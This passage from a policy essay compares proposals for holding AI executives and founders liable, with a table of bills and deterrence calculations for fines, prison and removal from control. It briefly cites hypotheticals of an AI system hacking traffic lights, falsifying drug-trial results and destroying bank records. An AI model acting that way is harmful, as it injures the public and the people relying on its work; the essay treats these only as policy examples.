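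The recollection also shows a weakness in the proposal. American food law, which covers supplements, can punish managers for violations they did not know about, so managers have a reason to look for problems. A rule that punishes only leaders who know about a danger gives leaders a reason not to look. California's quarterly reports to directors would help, because directors would receive the warnings whether or not they had asked for them.

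The parts of the proposal also differ in how easily a court could apply them. Prosecutors can use documents to prove that an executive hid a failed test. But to decide whether a safety team had enough money, a court would have to judge how a company should spend its budget, which courts normally avoid.

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, thinks existing criminal law is enough if prosecutors are willing to use it. Baker compares AI executives who push ahead without safeguards to drunk drivers. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, so the comparison supports penalties before any harm occurs. But drunk-driving laws are practical because a breath test can show whether a driver is over a fixed limit, and nobody has yet agreed on a similar measure for releasing an AI model.

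Baker's examples all start with damage: an AI system hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, falsifies the results of a drug trial, or destroys a bank's records. Baker chose these cases because Baker considers them far more likely than human extinction. A rich developer could probably pay for the harm in many of them, however, so they do not by themselves show that the company's liability is too small. For these cases, Baker has to argue that executives respond more strongly to the threat of prison than to their company's losses.

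An even stricter rule would punish executives whatever precautions they had taken. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would add safeguards if they faced prosecution whenever an autonomous system they created broke the law. They probably would add some, but a company with millions of agents in use might be unable to prevent every unlawful act, so even a careful chief executive could be guilty of a crime most weeks. Prosecutors would then choose which executives to charge, and executives might protect themselves better by seeking political allies than by adding more safeguards.

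Aguirre proposes that developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Safe harbours would exempt developers of more limited and controllable systems from strict liability. An appendix adds personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst of these cases.

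This is close to what Polinsky and Shavell recommended for companies and their employees. The safe harbours are a useful addition because they let executives reduce their risk by choosing a safer kind of system, without waiting to see whether a court approves of their precautions.

Gross negligence is hard to prove. But if executives owed this duty to victims as well as to the company, they could not defend a dangerous decision as good for shareholders.

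The table compares the proposals. The column on reimbursement assumes that Delaware's present rules continue to apply.

| Proposal | Who is liable | State of mind | Must harm come first? | Could the company reimburse a fine or damages? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate, as in the early SB 1047 | The officer who signs | Deliberate falsehood | No | No | State prosecutors |
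| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity | Unclear | No | No, if the person had reason to think the work was illegal | Probably federal prosecutors |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators, negligence for developers | Usually | Yes, after a mistake in good faith | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Liability for knowingly releasing a dangerous system | The leaders who decided | Mostly knowledge | No | Perhaps, if the release was lawful and in good faith | Not settled |
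| Strict liability for the company, fault for its leaders | Executives and board members | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Usually | Only if they acted in good faith | Victims and prosecutors |

Congress could copy the British rule that stops financial firms from paying their managers' fines or insuring against them. Without such a rule, companies could reimburse executives fined under the negligence offence in the Hawley–Murphy bill. Prison would then be the main threat to executives, and judges seldom impose long sentences for corporate negligence.

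### Fines large enough for a founder

An original calculation applies the earlier formula for deterring founders to a developer worth $1 trillion that could cause a $16 trillion disaster. A $20 billion safety measure would cut the chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $80 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 billion in expected losses.

A founder with 2 percent of the shares gains $300 million on average if the company skips the measure. Even if enforcement were certain, the founder would have to face a $60 billion penalty after the disaster to have a reason to make the company buy it. The founder's $20 billion in shares would be worthless by then, so the $60 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

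A smaller shareholding does not solve the problem. Dividing the necessary penalty by the value of the founder's shares, *sA*, gives

*W*/(*sA*) ≥ (*C*/(*dA*) − 1)/*q*

The founder's share *s* no longer appears on the right-hand side. In this example the ratio is 3, so a founder with any stake needs three times as much wealth outside the company as inside it. If only one disaster in ten leads to a penalty, the ratio is 30. Few founders of young companies have nearly that much wealth outside the company.

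Selling shares leaves a founder with less to gain from a risky decision and more money for a court to take. A founder whose entire wealth is in the company would reach the ratio of 3 by selling three quarters of the shares and keeping the money. Giving the shares away also reduces the founder's gain, but it doesn't add to what a court could collect.

Fines for skipping the measure, whether or not a disaster follows, are far more practical. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering the omission, the fine has to be $3 billion, or 15 percent of the founder's shares, to deter the founder. That percentage would be the same for a stake of any size, so lawmakers could set the fine as a share of the person's holding instead of a fixed sum. At the same rate of detection, a fixed fine of $20 million would deter only people who own less than about 0.013 percent of the company.

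A court may refuse to impose so large a fine before any harm has occurred, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. Smaller fines would be enough if inspectors caught more omissions. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the necessary fine falls to about $333 million, or 1.7 percent of the value of the founder's shares. A regulator with staff inside the company might detect a skipped mandatory test that reliably, but probably not a breach of a vague duty to be careful.

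### Prison and the loss of control

By the same arithmetic, a prison sentence for negligence after a disaster would have to be as bad for the founder as losing $30 billion, which is more than the founder owns. But the calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, which makes little sense for someone with $20 billion. A year in prison would change such a person's life far more than another $300 million would. Prison is therefore likely to deter founders more than the calculation implies, if they believe they could be convicted.

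Many founders also care about things other than money. A founder who believes that AI will transform the world, and that rivals will build it less safely, may accept a large personal risk to stay ahead. Losing the company could be a worse punishment for that founder than a fine.

A founder who controls the shareholders' votes has little reason to fear ordinary dismissal. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly 13 percent of Meta's shares but holds well over half of the votes, because some shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders cannot outvote him, so Meta's board has little power to remove him against his wishes. Only a court or regulator could reliably do so.

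A ban on holding office would not be enough, since a founder who keeps voting control can choose a loyal successor and go on giving instructions. Under American banking law, someone whom a regulator has barred from banking may not take part in running a bank or vote for its directors without permission. A similar order against an AI founder could remove the founder from office and also suspend their votes or force them to sell their shares.

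Such an order would punish a billionaire founder far more than most fines could, and it could be imposed for a falsified safety report or a defied shutdown order, years before any disaster. The founder's replacement might be no more careful, though, so the regulator would need to approve whoever took over, much as British regulators approve the heads of banks.

A government could abuse the power to remove the head of a leading AI company. Baker doubts that the current Justice Department would prosecute AI companies in the public interest, and fears that it would use the threat of prosecution to extract payments for President Trump. Baker would rely on state prosecutors instead, but many state attorneys general are elected politicians with their own ambitions. The risk of abuse is smaller if an independent court must first find that the head of the company broke a specific rule, and greatest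 if the offence is just being unreasonable about safety.
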